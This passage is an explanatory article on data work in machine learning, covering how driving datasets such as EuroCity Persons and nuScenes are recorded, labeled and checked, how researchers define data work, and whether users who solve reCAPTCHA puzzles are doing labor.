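# Data work in machine learning: the people who generate, label, clean and verify data

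## What is done to data before and after a model is trained

Data work is human labor that produces data or makes them usable. Hospitals and offices depend on it, and so does machine learning, the branch of computing in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. For example, a self-driving car's system for spotting pedestrians depends on drivers who record streets, engineers who sort the recordings, workers who mark the people in them, and specialists who study the finished system's mistakes. Much of this work happens before training, the stage in which a computer fits the system to the examples, but a good part happens afterwards.

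### Examples, labels and tests

A machine learning model is a mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A photograph goes in as a grid of color values, and the formula turns these into an output, such as the corners of a rectangle and the word "pedestrian". At first the output is useless. During training, a computer compares the output with the correct answer, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many thousands of photographs. The trained model's parameters link certain patterns of pixels to the answers people supplied, without anyone having entered a definition of a pedestrian.

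A label is the correct answer that someone attaches to an example. In a simple hypothetical case from *A Survey on Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Roh, Heo and Whang, 2018), a data scientist installs a camera in a gear factory, and people mark each picture as showing a normal or a defective part. For a driving system, the label is usually a box (a rectangle around an object) and a class such as "car" or "pedestrian".

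Engineers use the term ground truth for the labels they treat as correct. They have to rely on these labels because a computer can't compare a model's output with the street itself, only with what people recorded about it. In *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), Braun, Krebs and colleagues count a pedestrian as found when the area shared by the model's box and the human-drawn box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. A model's box that matches no human-drawn box generally counts as a false alarm, so if a worker overlooked a pedestrian and the model found her, the model's score drops even though it was right. Well-known datasets do contain faulty labels. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) reproduces a scene from KITTI, an influential driving dataset from 2012, in which the ground-truth box leaves out part of a car.

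A model can do very well on the photographs it was fitted to and still fail on new ones, so developers hold some labeled examples back. The EU's AI Act, reproduced in part on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines the resulting portions by their purpose. Training data are for fitting the model's parameters. Validation data are for tuning the settings that training doesn't change and for catching overfitting, which is when a model fits its training examples too closely. Testing data are for independently evaluating whether the system performs as expected.

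### The route of one photograph

EuroCity Persons consists of more than 47,300 street photographs. One might show a woman stepping into the road between two parked cars. Braun and colleagues describe most of the steps that such a photograph goes through.

A driver collects the images by driving with a camera running. The team mounted a camera behind a car's windshield and recorded 20 frames a second while driving through 31 cities in 12 European countries, which produced 53 hours of raw recording. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes how expert drivers in two specially equipped electric cars recorded nuScenes, a widely used dataset from Boston and Singapore. For *BDD100K* (2018), tens of thousands of drivers uploaded 100,000 videos of 40 seconds each.

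An engineer then splits the recording into separate pictures. Fifty-three hours at 20 frames a second make about 3.8 million frames, and most of them nearly repeat the one before. Braun and colleagues kept every 80th frame, or one every four seconds, and filtered no further, to limit the skew caused by picking out interesting pictures. Other datasets are reduced in several steps. Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026), in *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, began with 1,218,990 frames from a car with five cameras. They removed the stretches before and after the planned route, such as the final parking maneuver, then kept only two moments from each second, which left 156,345 frames.

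Duplicates and broken files can survive this, so engineers also clean the collection before paying people to label it. Software finds some of the defects. For *Drive-P2D* (2026), a test set built from older driving images, a neural network reduced each image to a list of numbers, and the developers treated two images as near-duplicates when the similarity of their lists exceeded 0.9. People have to check for other defects themselves. The nuScenes team compared the camera pictures with the readings of the car's laser scanner and discarded a whole scene if the two could not be aligned in time. For nuImages, a companion collection of 93,000 labeled photographs, the team removed pictures that were too dark or too light. They also looked through the thousand images with the largest pedestrians and removed about 50 to protect the privacy of the people in them.

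A worker then receives the photograph and a set of instructions, draws a box in a drawing program, and returns a class and the box's coordinates. For EuroCity Persons, the box had to enclose the whole person, so for the woman between the parked cars, the worker would have to estimate where her hidden legs end and record how much of her the car hides. Braun and colleagues asked for the sides of the box to be accurate to within two pixels. Anyone smaller than 20 pixels went into a region that the scoring ignores, and people on posters or reflected in store windows got a separate class.

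Annotators need rules even for a plain word like "pedestrian". Braun and colleagues decided to label a person on a scooter as a rider, with one box for the person and another for the scooter. Some projects don't settle such questions in advance. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025). One expert recalled doubts about whether a pedestrian on a scooter was relevant at all. Their *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), which draws on the same interviews, reports similar uncertainty over construction workers.

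In many projects, workers now correct existing labels instead of starting from scratch. For *BMD-45* (2026), a dataset of traffic-camera images, volunteers confirmed or tightened boxes already on the images, drew boxes around vehicles that had none and deleted empty boxes. This is presumably quicker than drawing every box. Braun and colleagues nevertheless rejected all automated help, because a test based on one program's boxes might favor similar programs.

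The photograph and its box then go to a reviewer, who accepts the label or sends it back. For EuroCity Persons, one team drew the boxes and another reviewed them, and a label could pass between the two several times. For nuScenes, the contractor Scale AI supplied the boxes after several rounds of checking that it did not document. Fong and colleagues then had their own team recheck the position, orientation and attributes of every box. Because it is hard to keep track of a whole scene in an editing program, they also turned each scene into a video with the boxes drawn in, and found several objects that had no box.

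This work is expensive. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* estimates that labeling nuScenes took about 7,937 hours and cost about $100,000. Reducing review can save money, but *RE for AI in Practice* mentions a case in which halving the rate of manual review left wrong classes undetected in the unchecked data.

A data scientist decides which photographs are worth paying to label, and has to make part of that decision before labeling begins. Fong and colleagues chose about three quarters of the nuImages photographs because an existing detection model's predictions on them were uncertain, with a preference for rare objects such as bicycles and for rain, snow and darkness. They sampled the remaining quarter uniformly so that the collection would still resemble ordinary driving.

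After the review, the data scientist divides the labeled pictures into training, validation and test sets. Braun and colleagues used 60 percent of theirs for training, 10 percent for validation and 30 percent for testing. When the car waits at a traffic light, the same pedestrian can appear in several consecutive pictures, and if some of these land in the training set and others in the test set, the test becomes too easy. The team therefore cut the recordings only where the car was moving faster than 7 kilometers per hour, and put the validation pictures between the other two portions. They also kept the test labels private, so outside researchers submit their models' boxes to a server, which returns a score.

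If the photograph of the woman is in the training set, it slightly changes the model's parameters, but if it is in the test set, developers use it only to measure the model's performance.

After a model is trained, people compare its boxes with the test labels and list the kinds of scene in which it fails. Braun and colleagues found that their best model mistook clothes, posters and reflections for people, and missed pedestrians who were small or partly hidden. Pedestrians whose heads were hidden were especially hard to detect because the training pictures contained few of them; parked cars usually hide the lower body instead. Engineers can use findings like these to decide which photographs to look for next.

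Checking continues after self-driving cars are on the road, and software does more of it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a program that looks for bad driving in the millions of miles the company's cars cover each week and leaves the most complicated cases to human engineers. Other programs label the relevant recordings, and the company then retrains its models and tests them in simulation. Waymo is describing its own methods, and it says little about the people involved.

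Automatic labeling has also changed how human labels are used. Schwarzkopf, Merkert and colleagues (2026), in *Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets*, observe that developers increasingly train driving models on huge machine-labeled datasets and evaluate them on small ones carefully labeled by people. Gohari and colleagues, for example, drew 3,169 boxes by hand in 750 images and used them only for evaluation. They compared three existing models against these boxes and used the best one, a large model too slow to run in a car, to label the rest of the collection. They then trained a smaller, faster model on those machine-made labels, and its average score against the human boxes rose from 34 to 50 out of 100.

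### Two ways of buying the work

Organizations that want labels, called requesters, often outsource the work, mainly to crowdsourcing platforms or business process outsourcing (BPO) companies. Miceli and Posada (2022) studied both arrangements in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, using interviews, observation and 210 instruction documents from three crowdsourcing platforms in Venezuela and one BPO company in Argentina.

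A crowdsourcing platform is a website that splits a job into small tasks and offers them to many people, who work from home and count as independent contractors. Software does most of the managing, and pay can be as low as a few cents per task. A BPO company does the work under contract with its own staff and ordinary managers, and often specializes in one kind of data or labeling. It charges considerably more per piece, but many machine learning companies prefer it because they expect better data and can talk directly to the people in charge.

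Workers at BPO companies and on platforms do much the same tasks. In the case of the woman between the parked cars, the main difference is what happens when a worker is unsure how to label her. At a BPO company, the worker can ask a supervisor, who can ask the client. A platform worker may have only the written instructions.

Some developers use their own staff or volunteers instead of buying labeling work. An in-house team spent about 10,000 working hours labeling *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a European driving dataset, and volunteers in an organized challenge corrected the bounding boxes for *BMD-45*.

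### From boxes to answers

The model behind a chatbot first trains on enormous amounts of text. Workers do not need to label this text, because the next word of each passage serves as the correct answer. This training makes the model fluent but not good at answering questions, so developers have people write answers for the model to imitate, and have them rate or rank the answers it produces.

Both kinds of task are somewhat older than the chatbot boom. Miceli and Posada, who finished their fieldwork in 2021, found workers who compared two lists of search suggestions and picked the better one. Others posed as an automated assistant and answered a user's question from a set of facts. The label in these tasks is a preference or a paragraph. A reviewer has to judge whether a written answer is true and helps the person who asked, and can't measure that the way they can measure whether the side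 of a bounding box is two pixels off.

The driver, the worker with the drawing program, the reviewer, the data scientist and the writer of model answers all contribute to what a model does. Their pay and autonomy differ a good deal. They also differ in how well they know the purpose of their work. A data scientist picks photographs with a purpose in mind, while an expert interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues said that annotators sometimes do not understand why they are labeling certain things. These differences raise the question of whether the activities are one kind of work.

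## Where the term data work came from and what it covers

The idea that such different activities belong together comes largely from studies of hospitals. A nurse records a patient's temperature, a clerk turns the record into billing codes, and an analyst uses the codes to compare one hospital with another. All three produce data or make it usable without building software, and by 2016 researchers were calling this data work. Researchers who study machine learning now use the term mostly for the work of a smaller group, the people who label examples and check a model's outputs, often for low pay.

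### From hospitals to machine learning

*Data-work in healthcare* (Bossen, Pine and colleagues, 2016) announced a workshop at a San Francisco conference on computer-supported cooperative work, the study of how people use computers to work together. Hospitals were putting their records into large shared computer systems. The systems were still used mainly to keep medical records, but hospitals increasingly reused the data for purposes such as management and holding staff to account. The organizers wanted to know how this reuse affected people's work, and they listed new occupations among the topics.

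The phrase is made of two ordinary words and may well be older. Fischer, Crabtree and colleagues (2017), in *Data Work*, use it for something quite different, and mention having used it in an earlier study. They followed advisors from a Bristol charity who visit low-income households with problems such as damp, cold or high fuel bills. The advisors put temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide sensors in clients' homes, practised interpreting the resulting line charts with one another, and then went through the charts with the clients. Eight households completed the study. A chart might show that a bedroom becomes humid every evening, but only someone who lives there can explain what happens in the room at that hour, and without that explanation the advisor can hardly recommend a remedy. Fischer and colleagues count this joint interpretation as part of data work, along with collecting the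 readings and acting on them.

The healthcare group met again at a workshop in Sheffield in August 2017. *Contextualising data work in Healthcare* (Foster and Lin, 2017), written for that workshop, analyzed Care.data, an English project for pooling patients' records. Another workshop followed in 2018, and Aarhus University's page for the event lists clinicians, administrators, patients, caregivers and outside consultants among the people who do data work. Many of the professionals had no training for it and did not necessarily see it as part of their job.

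Two definitions of data work appeared in the summer of 2019. *Data Work* (Fiske, Prainsack and Buyx, 2019) discussed patients and health professionals who have to make sense of genetic tests, health apps and similar sources. Like Fischer and colleagues, Fiske's team drew on the sociologist Anselm Strauss, who had called attention to the extra effort people spend coordinating their tasks. A month later, *Data work in healthcare* (Bossen, Pine and colleagues, 2019) introduced a journal issue of 13 papers on the subject.

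People who studied machine learning had been describing similar labor under other names. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) cites research on this labor from as early as 2015. In 2020 Paola Tubaro and colleagues divided it into "AI preparation", "AI verification" and "AI impersonation", in which people do a job that customers believe a program is doing. By 2022 some researchers in this field were calling it data work. Miceli and Posada, who studied outsourced labeling, also cited research on data work by medical and education professionals.

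The same spring, *Investigating Data Work Across Domains* (Pine, Bossen and colleagues, 2022) announced a one-day workshop at CHI, a large conference on how people use computers. The organizers included Claus Bossen, Kathleen Pine and Naja Holten Møller, who had studied hospitals, and Milagros Miceli, who had studied outsourced labeling. They reused the seven activities from Bossen and colleagues' 2019 definition, in the same order, and planned to draw up a set of core tasks with the participants.

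The workshop did not settle the matter. The narrow meaning has become common in machine learning. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for example, says in a 2024 document quoted in *Decoding Alignment* (2025) that it hires "data work platforms", which manage "data workers". These workers choose between a model's outputs, grade them, and try to provoke unsafe ones. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) uses data work almost as a synonym for annotation.

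Many hospital researchers still use the wide meaning. Bossen, Knudsen and Pedersen (2025) found 90 papers to review in *Working with Data in Healthcare*. Some researchers have moved closer to the machine learning usage. In *Constructing Healthy Data*, Bertelsen, Bossen and colleagues (2025) describe data work as the human labor underlying both big data and artificial intelligence, and *Making Visible the Expertise* is about the healthcare data workers on whom AI systems depend.

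### The definitions side by side

Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2024), who studied an outsourcing company in Kenya and Uganda, give the narrowest of the main definitions in *A typology of artificial intelligence data work*. They call their subject "AI data work".

| Definition | Activities | Who does them | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bossen and colleagues (2019) | Creating, collecting, managing, curating, analyzing, interpreting and communicating data | Anyone | Any |
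| Fiske and colleagues | Technological, analytical and emotional work | Everyone in the healthcare system, including patients | Making data meaningful for treatment and for the person |
| Miceli and Posada | Collecting, curating, classifying, labeling and verifying data | Users, developers and outsourced workers; the study covers only outsourced workers | Machine learning |
| Muldoon and colleagues | Preparing and evaluating datasets and model outputs | Often low-paid outsourced workers; never software developers or machine learning engineers | Machine learning |

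Bossen and colleagues' list is long partly because they were introducing papers about doctors, nurses, patients, clerks, medical coders and technical staff, and needed words that fitted all of them. They were also responding to some enthusiasts for big data, who treat hospital data as "exhaust", a readily available by-product of care. Bossen and colleagues reply that someone has to filter and interpret even a by-product, and that people transform the data again each time they reuse them. For example, a measurement of the quality of care reuses billing data, which in turn reuse what clinicians wrote in the medical record. A definition of data work that stopped at recording would cover only what the clinicians did.

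Fiske and colleagues are more interested in what data mean for one patient. In one of their illustrative cases, a woman considering having a child hears that her brother may carry a genetic condition. She has to decide whether to take a test and whom to ask about the result. Cases like this help explain why their definition includes emotional work, which none of the other definitions mention. In another case, a man reads a health app's terms of service and wonders whether to sign away the rights to his data. Fiske and colleagues count this reading as data work, even though he may never use the app or produce any data with it.

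Miceli and Posada's list omits analysis and communication, presumably because the data they write about go into a training program and not to a doctor or manager. They first define data work fairly broadly, so that users, developers and outsourced workers all do it at any point in the development and use of an AI system. For the rest of their article, they restrict the term to labor outsourced through crowdsourcing platforms and BPO companies, because the whole of data production was too large for one article and they wanted to study the power that requesters have over workers. Developers therefore remain in the study as the people who commission the work.

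Miceli and Posada vary their list. Their summary of the same article mentions generating data, annotating data and evaluating outputs, while *Documenting Data Production Processes* (Miceli, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists only generation, annotation and verification. The difference hardly matters for someone who draws boxes around pedestrians, but it matters more for someone who tests a finished chatbot, because that person is checking a model rather than a dataset. Only the version that mentions outputs clearly includes that task.

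Muldoon and colleagues say they follow Miceli and Posada, but they exclude software developers and machine learning engineers because their subject is the hidden labor that makes the engineers' more visible work possible.

### Hard cases

The differences are easier to see in cases where it is not obvious whether someone is doing data work.

A reCAPTCHA is a test that websites use to keep out automated programs, for example by asking a visitor to click on every picture that contains a traffic light. The answers can also serve as labels. Miceli and Posada include people who solve these tests among those who do data work. Bossen and colleagues' definition also covers them, because it requires only an activity, and clicking on the pictures creates data. Miceli and Posada, however, define data work as labor, so including these visitors implies that a few seconds of clicking to reach a website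 is labor, a point on which researchers disagree. Muldoon and colleagues' typology excludes the visitors because it covers only companies that provide paid services.

Bossen and colleagues' examples of data work include a nurse entering a patient's temperature. Under the machine learning definitions, if the hospital uses the number only to treat the patient, the nurse has done no data work for machine learning. If a company later trains a model on the hospital's records, she has helped produce its training data, perhaps years earlier and without knowing it. Muldoon and colleagues accept this, saying that data work in healthcare can count as AI data work when it is for an AI system. Because the same task can count in one hospital and not in another, the definitions are awkward for describing a nurse's job, but they make sense for tracing where a model's data came from.

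Definitions of data work disagree about an engineer who writes a script to remove near-duplicate photographs. She does data work according to Bossen and colleagues, because the script curates a dataset, and under Miceli and Posada's general definition, which names developers. Muldoon and colleagues exclude her because of her job title. But they also mention that some companies have their own machine learning engineers prepare datasets, which takes the engineers away from work that needs more training. An engineer who spends a week labeling pictures by hand is doing the same task as an outsourced annotator, so it seems odd to say that only the annotator is doing data work. The exclusion is more useful for choosing whom to study than for defining data work.

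Bossen and colleagues' definition covers an analyst who presents a chart to hospital managers, because the analyst is interpreting and communicating data. *Who does the work of data?*, by Holten Møller, Bossen and colleagues, describes an analyst who prepares slides to explain a rise in cases of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, using diagnosis codes that other employees have checked and entered. Research by Pedersen and Bossen, reported by Aarhus University, classes business intelligence staff, who analyze an organization's own data, as "third-order data workers". Neither Miceli and Posada nor Muldoon and colleagues would include the hospital analyst unless the presentation fed into a model.

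The analyst's case also shows a weakness in the wide definition. If communicating data is enough, a newsreader who announces tomorrow's temperatures is doing data work, and so is a politician who quotes the unemployment rate. Bossen and colleagues do not say where the definition stops. This causes little trouble in a study of one hospital, because the setting limits who could count as a data worker, but the definition would be hard to use for counting data workers in a whole economy.

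Content moderators decide whether posts on a social media site break its rules. Muldoon and colleagues exclude them if their work does not feed into the production of AI. The Conversation's *An AI job boom?* includes moderating among the tasks that make data usable for training. The two positions are compatible. A moderator who takes down a violent video is enforcing the site's rules, but if the company saves the decision and uses it to train an automatic filter, the moderator has also labeled an example. Like the nurse, the moderator may not know this. It is harder to say whether moderators fit Bossen and colleagues' definition. They understand data as facts, numbers, letters and symbols that describe something, which fits many posts, and removing posts could count as managing or curating them, but a reading that broad would also include nearly all office work.

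All of these definitions describe what people do, so a task such as labeling text stops being data work when a language model takes it over, even if the resulting labels are identical. People still do data work around the model when they write its instructions, choose the texts and, as Gohari and colleagues did with their driving pictures, compare a sample of its labels with human ones.

In 2019, Bossen and colleagues thought that speech recognition and data mining might replace part of the data work in hospitals, while people might do more of the work that calls for interpretation. Language models now also produce labels that take some interpretation, such as whether a review is sarcastic, so it is less clear now which work will be left to people.

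### Microwork, ghost work and digital labor

The term "data work" names what people do, whereas competing terms mostly describe how companies obtain the labor or how visible it is.

Microwork consists of short tasks that requesters post on crowdsourcing platforms. Muldoon and colleagues trace the word to a 2006 talk in which Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, presented Mechanical Turk, the company's platform for such tasks. Leila Janah, the founder of the outsourcing company Sama, later promoted microwork as a way out of poverty for people in East Africa. Labeling a photograph for a cent is both microwork and data work. Translating a sentence or filling in a consumer survey on the same platform is microwork, but Muldoon and colleagues don't count it as AI data work. Bossen and colleagues' definition would include the survey, since the answers are data. Much data work is not microwork. Sama,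 for example, trains its staff for particular kinds of labeling and records each person's skills, and many had worked there for at least three to five years when Muldoon and colleagues visited.

Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri popularized the term ghost work with a 2019 book of that name. They use it for the human labor behind apps, websites and AI systems that is hard to see from outside, including answering customers in a chat window, checking their accounts, and longer jobs that demand experience. Ghost work only partly overlaps with data work. A customer may well mistake the person in the chat window for a program, but that person isn't necessarily preparing data. A data scientist who cleans a dataset in the same office as her manager is doing data work, but her labor isn't hidden.

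In WageIndicator Foundation's *Ghostwork*, an interview about platform workers in Europe, Claartje ter Hoeven of Utrecht University calls ghostwork "a catchy term" but says that scientists now prefer "datawork". Her own project still has the older name. The newer term emphasizes the task rather than the workers' invisibility, and it may also be more respectful, since "ghost" describes the workers as outsiders see them.

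Digital labor is the loosest of these terms. Writers use it for work that digital platforms organize or profit from. This can include driving for a ride-hailing app, and some writers also count unpaid posting on social media. A driver's trips produce location data that the company can use to train its software, but passengers pay for the ride. The nurse with the thermometer does data work without a digital platform.

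Muldoon and colleagues also reject two less common terms, crowdwork and cloudwork. Some authors use crowdwork so broadly that it covers freelance design and even Airbnb rentals. Cloudwork means work done remotely through a platform, so it includes web design but excludes annotators who work together in an office in Nairobi.

### A wide term or a narrow one

Holten Møller and colleagues argue for a wide term because managers overlook part of the work. In Denmark, the business case for a new electronic record system assumed that hospitals would eventually not need medical secretaries, and architects designed new hospitals without space for them. But the secretaries' tasks, such as verifying diagnosis codes and completing the record of a visit, would remain. An analyst clearly works with data, while a secretary who corrects a code seems to be doing routine office work. Calling both data workers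 makes it harder to overlook the secretary's work when funding the analyst's.

The broad term also shows how much one person's work depends on another's. If a physician leaves out a detail, the coder can't record the patient's sepsis properly, and the analyst's chart will be wrong however well she draws it. In machine learning, an annotator's oversight can distort a model's score in the same way. Coders and annotators also share some skill in classifying unclear cases. A coder has to fit an untidy illness into a fixed list of diagnoses, and an annotator has to decide whether a person on a scooter is a pedestrian or a rider. Someone who studied only annotators might think this difficulty was unique to AI.

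The case for a narrow term is based on differences in pay and power. A developer who writes labeling instructions and a worker in Venezuela who follows them for a few cents a task both do data work in the wide sense, but the developer can change the instructions and the worker usually can't. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) contrasts well-paid engineers and data scientists with the underpaid data workers who supply most of the labor behind AI. An average wage for "data workers" that included both groups would be close to meaningless. *Reimagining Data Work* describes a similar division, in which small groups of researchers and practitioners set the categories and large numbers of other people apply them.

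Muldoon and colleagues think that even writers who discuss only data work for AI often group together arrangements that they should separate. They sort providers by whether the workers are on-site employees or self-employed people working in different places, whether the provider specializes in AI, and whether it belongs to the company building the model. This gives six types, from general platforms like Mechanical Turk to a company's own annotation staff. The type affects the data as well as the workers. A client can return a faulty batch to a BPO company with comments, but usually can't do so with a platform, where each worker submits separate tasks and may never see the project again.

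A narrow definition can assume what a study ought to find out. *Cleaning up data work* (2024) defines data work as "routinized" information processing in support of AI, and *Where does AI come from?* notes that people typically describe the tasks as simple, short and repetitive. That fairly describes much labeling. But if data work is routine by definition, researchers cannot discover that it takes skill, and the definition excludes a physician who writes difficult questions to test a medical chatbot. Trying to provoke unsafe answers from a model, which Anthropic lists among its data workers' tasks, does not sound especially routine either. *Decoding Alignment* reports that more than 70 percent of the crowdworkers in an earlier Anthropic project had an undergraduate or master's degree. The work may not have required a degree, but the figure is evidence against defining data workers as low-skilled.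 Muldoon and colleagues avoid most of this problem by saying only that companies "often" outsource the work to low-paid and marginalized people.

The complaint that a wide term hides power applies more strongly to some studies than to others. Bossen, Knudsen and Pedersen found that power and politics was one of the four main themes in the healthcare literature, where the wide meaning is more common. Holten Møller and colleagues worked with a Danish union of clerical workers on a set of questions that employees can use to show managers what they do with data. A union can do this because the secretaries and their managers work for the same hospitals. A platform worker may not know who the requester is, and the requester can replace her without speaking to her. A researcher who calls both secretaries and platform workers data workers therefore has to say who employs each group and on what terms.

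## Users who generate data: by-product or work?

Many people who supply data for machine learning have neither an employer, as a hospital secretary does, nor a requester who pays for each task, as a platform worker does. They search the web, post photographs or prove to a website that they are human, and a company keeps the resulting data. Miceli and Posada count these users among the people who do data work, but it is not obvious that someone looking for a recipe is working for a search company.

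### Clicks, posts and puzzles

Some data are by-products of things people do for other reasons. When someone searches for a recipe, skips three results and opens the fourth, the search company can record the click and use many clicks like it to improve its ranking. A phone in a moving car reports its position, and a navigation company can use the positions of thousands of phones to estimate the speed of traffic.

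People also make content for one another that developers later use for training. A programmer may publish code for others to run, or a traveler may post a photograph for her friends. Li, Vincent and colleagues observe in *The Dimensions of Data Labor* (2023) that they know a website is storing what they upload, but often don't know what companies will do with it later. Someone who wrote an encyclopedia article in 2010 could hardly have foreseen that it would be used to train chatbots. Artists and programmers may also depend on this content for their livelihood. Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures, and GitHub Copilot, which writes code, were both trained on such work.

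Finally, a company can design a task to get labels from users. The best-known example is reCAPTCHA, whose puzzles resemble paid annotation, except that the user gets access to a website instead of money.

### How reCAPTCHA collected labels

Early CAPTCHAs showed random, distorted letters, and nobody had any further use for the answers. In 2008, von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues described in *reCAPTCHA* how they had replaced the letters with words that computers had failed to read in old books and newspapers.

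First, two optical character recognition (OCR) programs converted the same scanned page into text. If their results for a word differed, or if the word was not in an English dictionary, the system marked it as suspicious. In one example, the unreadable word was "morning".

The system distorted the picture of this word further and showed it to a website visitor beside "overlooks", a control word for which it already had the answer. The two words appeared in random order. If the visitor typed "overlooks" correctly, the system treated her as human and recorded her other answer as a plausible guess.

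One visitor's answer was not enough, so the system showed the same word to other visitors with a different distortion. Each visitor's answer counted as one vote and each OCR program's as half a vote, and a spelling needed at least 2.5 votes to win. Two visitors who agreed with each other and with one of the programs were therefore enough. If three visitors agreed on a spelling that differed from both programs' answers, that spelling also won, and the word became a control word for later visitors. If six people asked for a different pair before any spelling had won, the system discarded the word as unreadable. About 68 percent of the words needed only two human answers.

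To test reCAPTCHA's accuracy, von Ahn's team used 50 *New York Times* articles from five years between 1860 and 1970. The system got 99.1 percent of the 24,080 words right, while a standard OCR program got 83.5 percent. Two professional transcribers produced the comparison text, which originally contained 189 errors, almost as many as reCAPTCHA's 216. In the system's first year, people solved more than 1.2 billion puzzles and deciphered over 440 million words, enough for about 17,600 books.

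Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009. According to *Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023), the company replaced words with pictures from Street View in 2012 because programs were getting good at reading distorted text. Google openly said, on a page quoted at Skeptics Stack Exchange (2016), that users' answers helped to annotate images and build machine learning datasets.

The current system relies much less on puzzles. According to Google Cloud's *reCAPTCHA keys overview*, it gives the website a risk score based on how the visitor behaves, and in some settings it never shows a puzzle. In July, McNeal (2026) reported in *Google wants you to prove you're human with a controversial new reCAPTCHA challenge* that Google is also testing a check in which visitors perform gestures, such as a wave, in front of a webcam.

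It is unclear whether Google still uses the remaining reCAPTCHA puzzles to label images. In Google Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company commits to processing customers' reCAPTCHA data only as needed to run the service and keep its security effective. That seems to rule out using the puzzle answers to improve maps, for example, but Google does not specifically mention the answers.

### The argument that users are working

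The idea that ordinary internet use is labor is older than current machine learning models. Li and colleagues quote Tiziana Terranova, a writer on digital labor, who described the internet as "animated by cultural and technical labor through and through". Later researchers applied the idea to people who interact with YouTube videos or manage online communities.

Companies currently treat data as capital that belongs to whoever collects it. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018) proposes treating data at least partly as the product of users' labor and paying them for it. They argue that the present arrangement gives users little reason to supply good data and distributes the gains unequally. In a Brookings summary with the same title, they add that such payments might provide income and a sense of purpose if AI displaces many traditional jobs.

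Li and colleagues define data labor as "activities that produce digital records useful for capital generation". This definition covers a paid annotator, an unpaid photographer and a driver whose phone reports its position. They regard data labor as one part of data work, mainly generating data rather than cleaning or filtering it.

The argument that users are working when they generate data rests on three claims: generating data takes effort, it creates value for a company, and users could bargain over the terms. Each claim is true of some users and doubtful for others.

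### Effort and intention

A careful answer on a programming forum can take an hour to write, so it is easy to see as work. Li and colleagues' definition of "labor" does not require effort, so it also includes people whose phones report their location while they sleep. Defined this broadly, "labor" means little more than being a source of data.

Solving a puzzle takes effort, but producing a label in the process may add none. Von Ahn and colleagues timed a thousand people on a conventional CAPTCHA and another thousand on reCAPTCHA. The averages were 13.5 and 13.1 seconds, and the difference was not statistically significant. If a website needed some test, its visitors would have spent the time anyway, but with reCAPTCHA somebody else could use their answers.

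Many users also don't intend to produce data. An accountant who looks up a tax rule for a client is working, but it would be strange to say that she is also working for the search company. Lack of intention can't settle the question by itself, because a nurse who records a temperature may not intend to produce training data either, and she is clearly working. In both cases the harder question is whether the person is working for the company that later uses the data.

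Users sometimes care what their data is used for. Von Ahn and colleagues found many blog posts praising reCAPTCHA, and thought some people accepted the test more willingly because they were helping to digitize books. Li and colleagues cite research in which contributors to Wikidata, a free database, said they would be less motivated if their contributions mainly served profit. Companies therefore have a good reason to disclose what they do with data, whether or not producing it counts as labor.

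### Value and free services

Searles and colleagues estimated that people had spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA by 2023, which would be $6.1 billion in unpaid wages at roughly the US minimum wage. They valued the resulting labels at between $8.75 billion and $32.3 billion, based on a price of $35 to $129 per thousand labeled items.

Both figures are very rough. The researchers assumed 100 million puzzles a day throughout, based on a 2010 report that the service had that many daily users. A customer who orders particular labels may also pay far more for them than Google gained from an average puzzle. And if websites would otherwise have used another test, most of the 819 million hours should be counted as time spent keeping out automated programs rather than labeling. Still, the estimates make it plausible that a few seconds from each of many people can be worth a lot to a company.

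The usual reply is that users get something in return, such as free search, maps or email. They could still be working, as a farmhand paid in room and board is, but "unpaid" is too simple a description. The dispute is then about whether the exchange is fair. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues think it is not, because a few large companies acquire most of the data. Such a company can keep what it pays low, as the only big employer in a town can.

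The strength of the argument that users get a free service in return for their data depends on who uses the data. Someone whose clicks improve a search engine gets better search results. A visitor who solves a CAPTCHA benefits less directly, through a website with less spam. But if a developer copies a photographer's pictures from a website to train an image generator, the photographer got a free service from the website and may have received nothing from the developer.

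### One person's data

Even if the exchange is unfair, a single user has almost nothing to bargain with. If a visitor refuses to type "morning", the system can show the word to someone else. Searles and colleagues measured an average of 10.4 seconds for an image puzzle, so someone solving one every day would earn about $8 a year at the wage they assumed. Removing one blog from the billions of web pages used to train a language model would hardly change the model.

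Skeptics can fairly conclude that payments to individuals would be tiny, but this also supports the comparison with labor. A large employer can usually replace one worker more easily than the worker can find another job, which is a main reason workers form unions. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues therefore propose "data labor unions", which would negotiate payments, threaten strikes and certify the quality of members' data. Campaigners founded a data union in the Netherlands in 2018.

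Individual ownership might even make matters worse. In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) model employees whose expertise a firm can turn into training data. If each employee owns her data, one person's sale strengthens the firm's position against the others, and all of them may end up worse off. Collective ownership gives the best result in the model. Platform users are not employees, but they could face a similar problem, because a developer who has bought one photographer's pictures of bridges has less need for another's.

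Some users are harder to replace. Li and colleagues give the example of people who write in languages that existing training data do not cover, and compare them to translators of rare languages, who can charge more. Such users might have some bargaining power even as a small group.

Research on data as labor, including *Data Leverage* (2020), also considers how users could put pressure on a company without a formal union. They could withhold their data in a "data strike", feed the company misleading data, or give their data to a competitor. These tactics all need many participants. People who solve reCAPTCHA puzzles do so alone and have no easy way to find one another. Reddit users do talk to one another, and the site's volunteer moderators have collectively negotiated for better tools, but a user who leaves a community in protest loses her contacts there.

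### What users can refuse or be paid for

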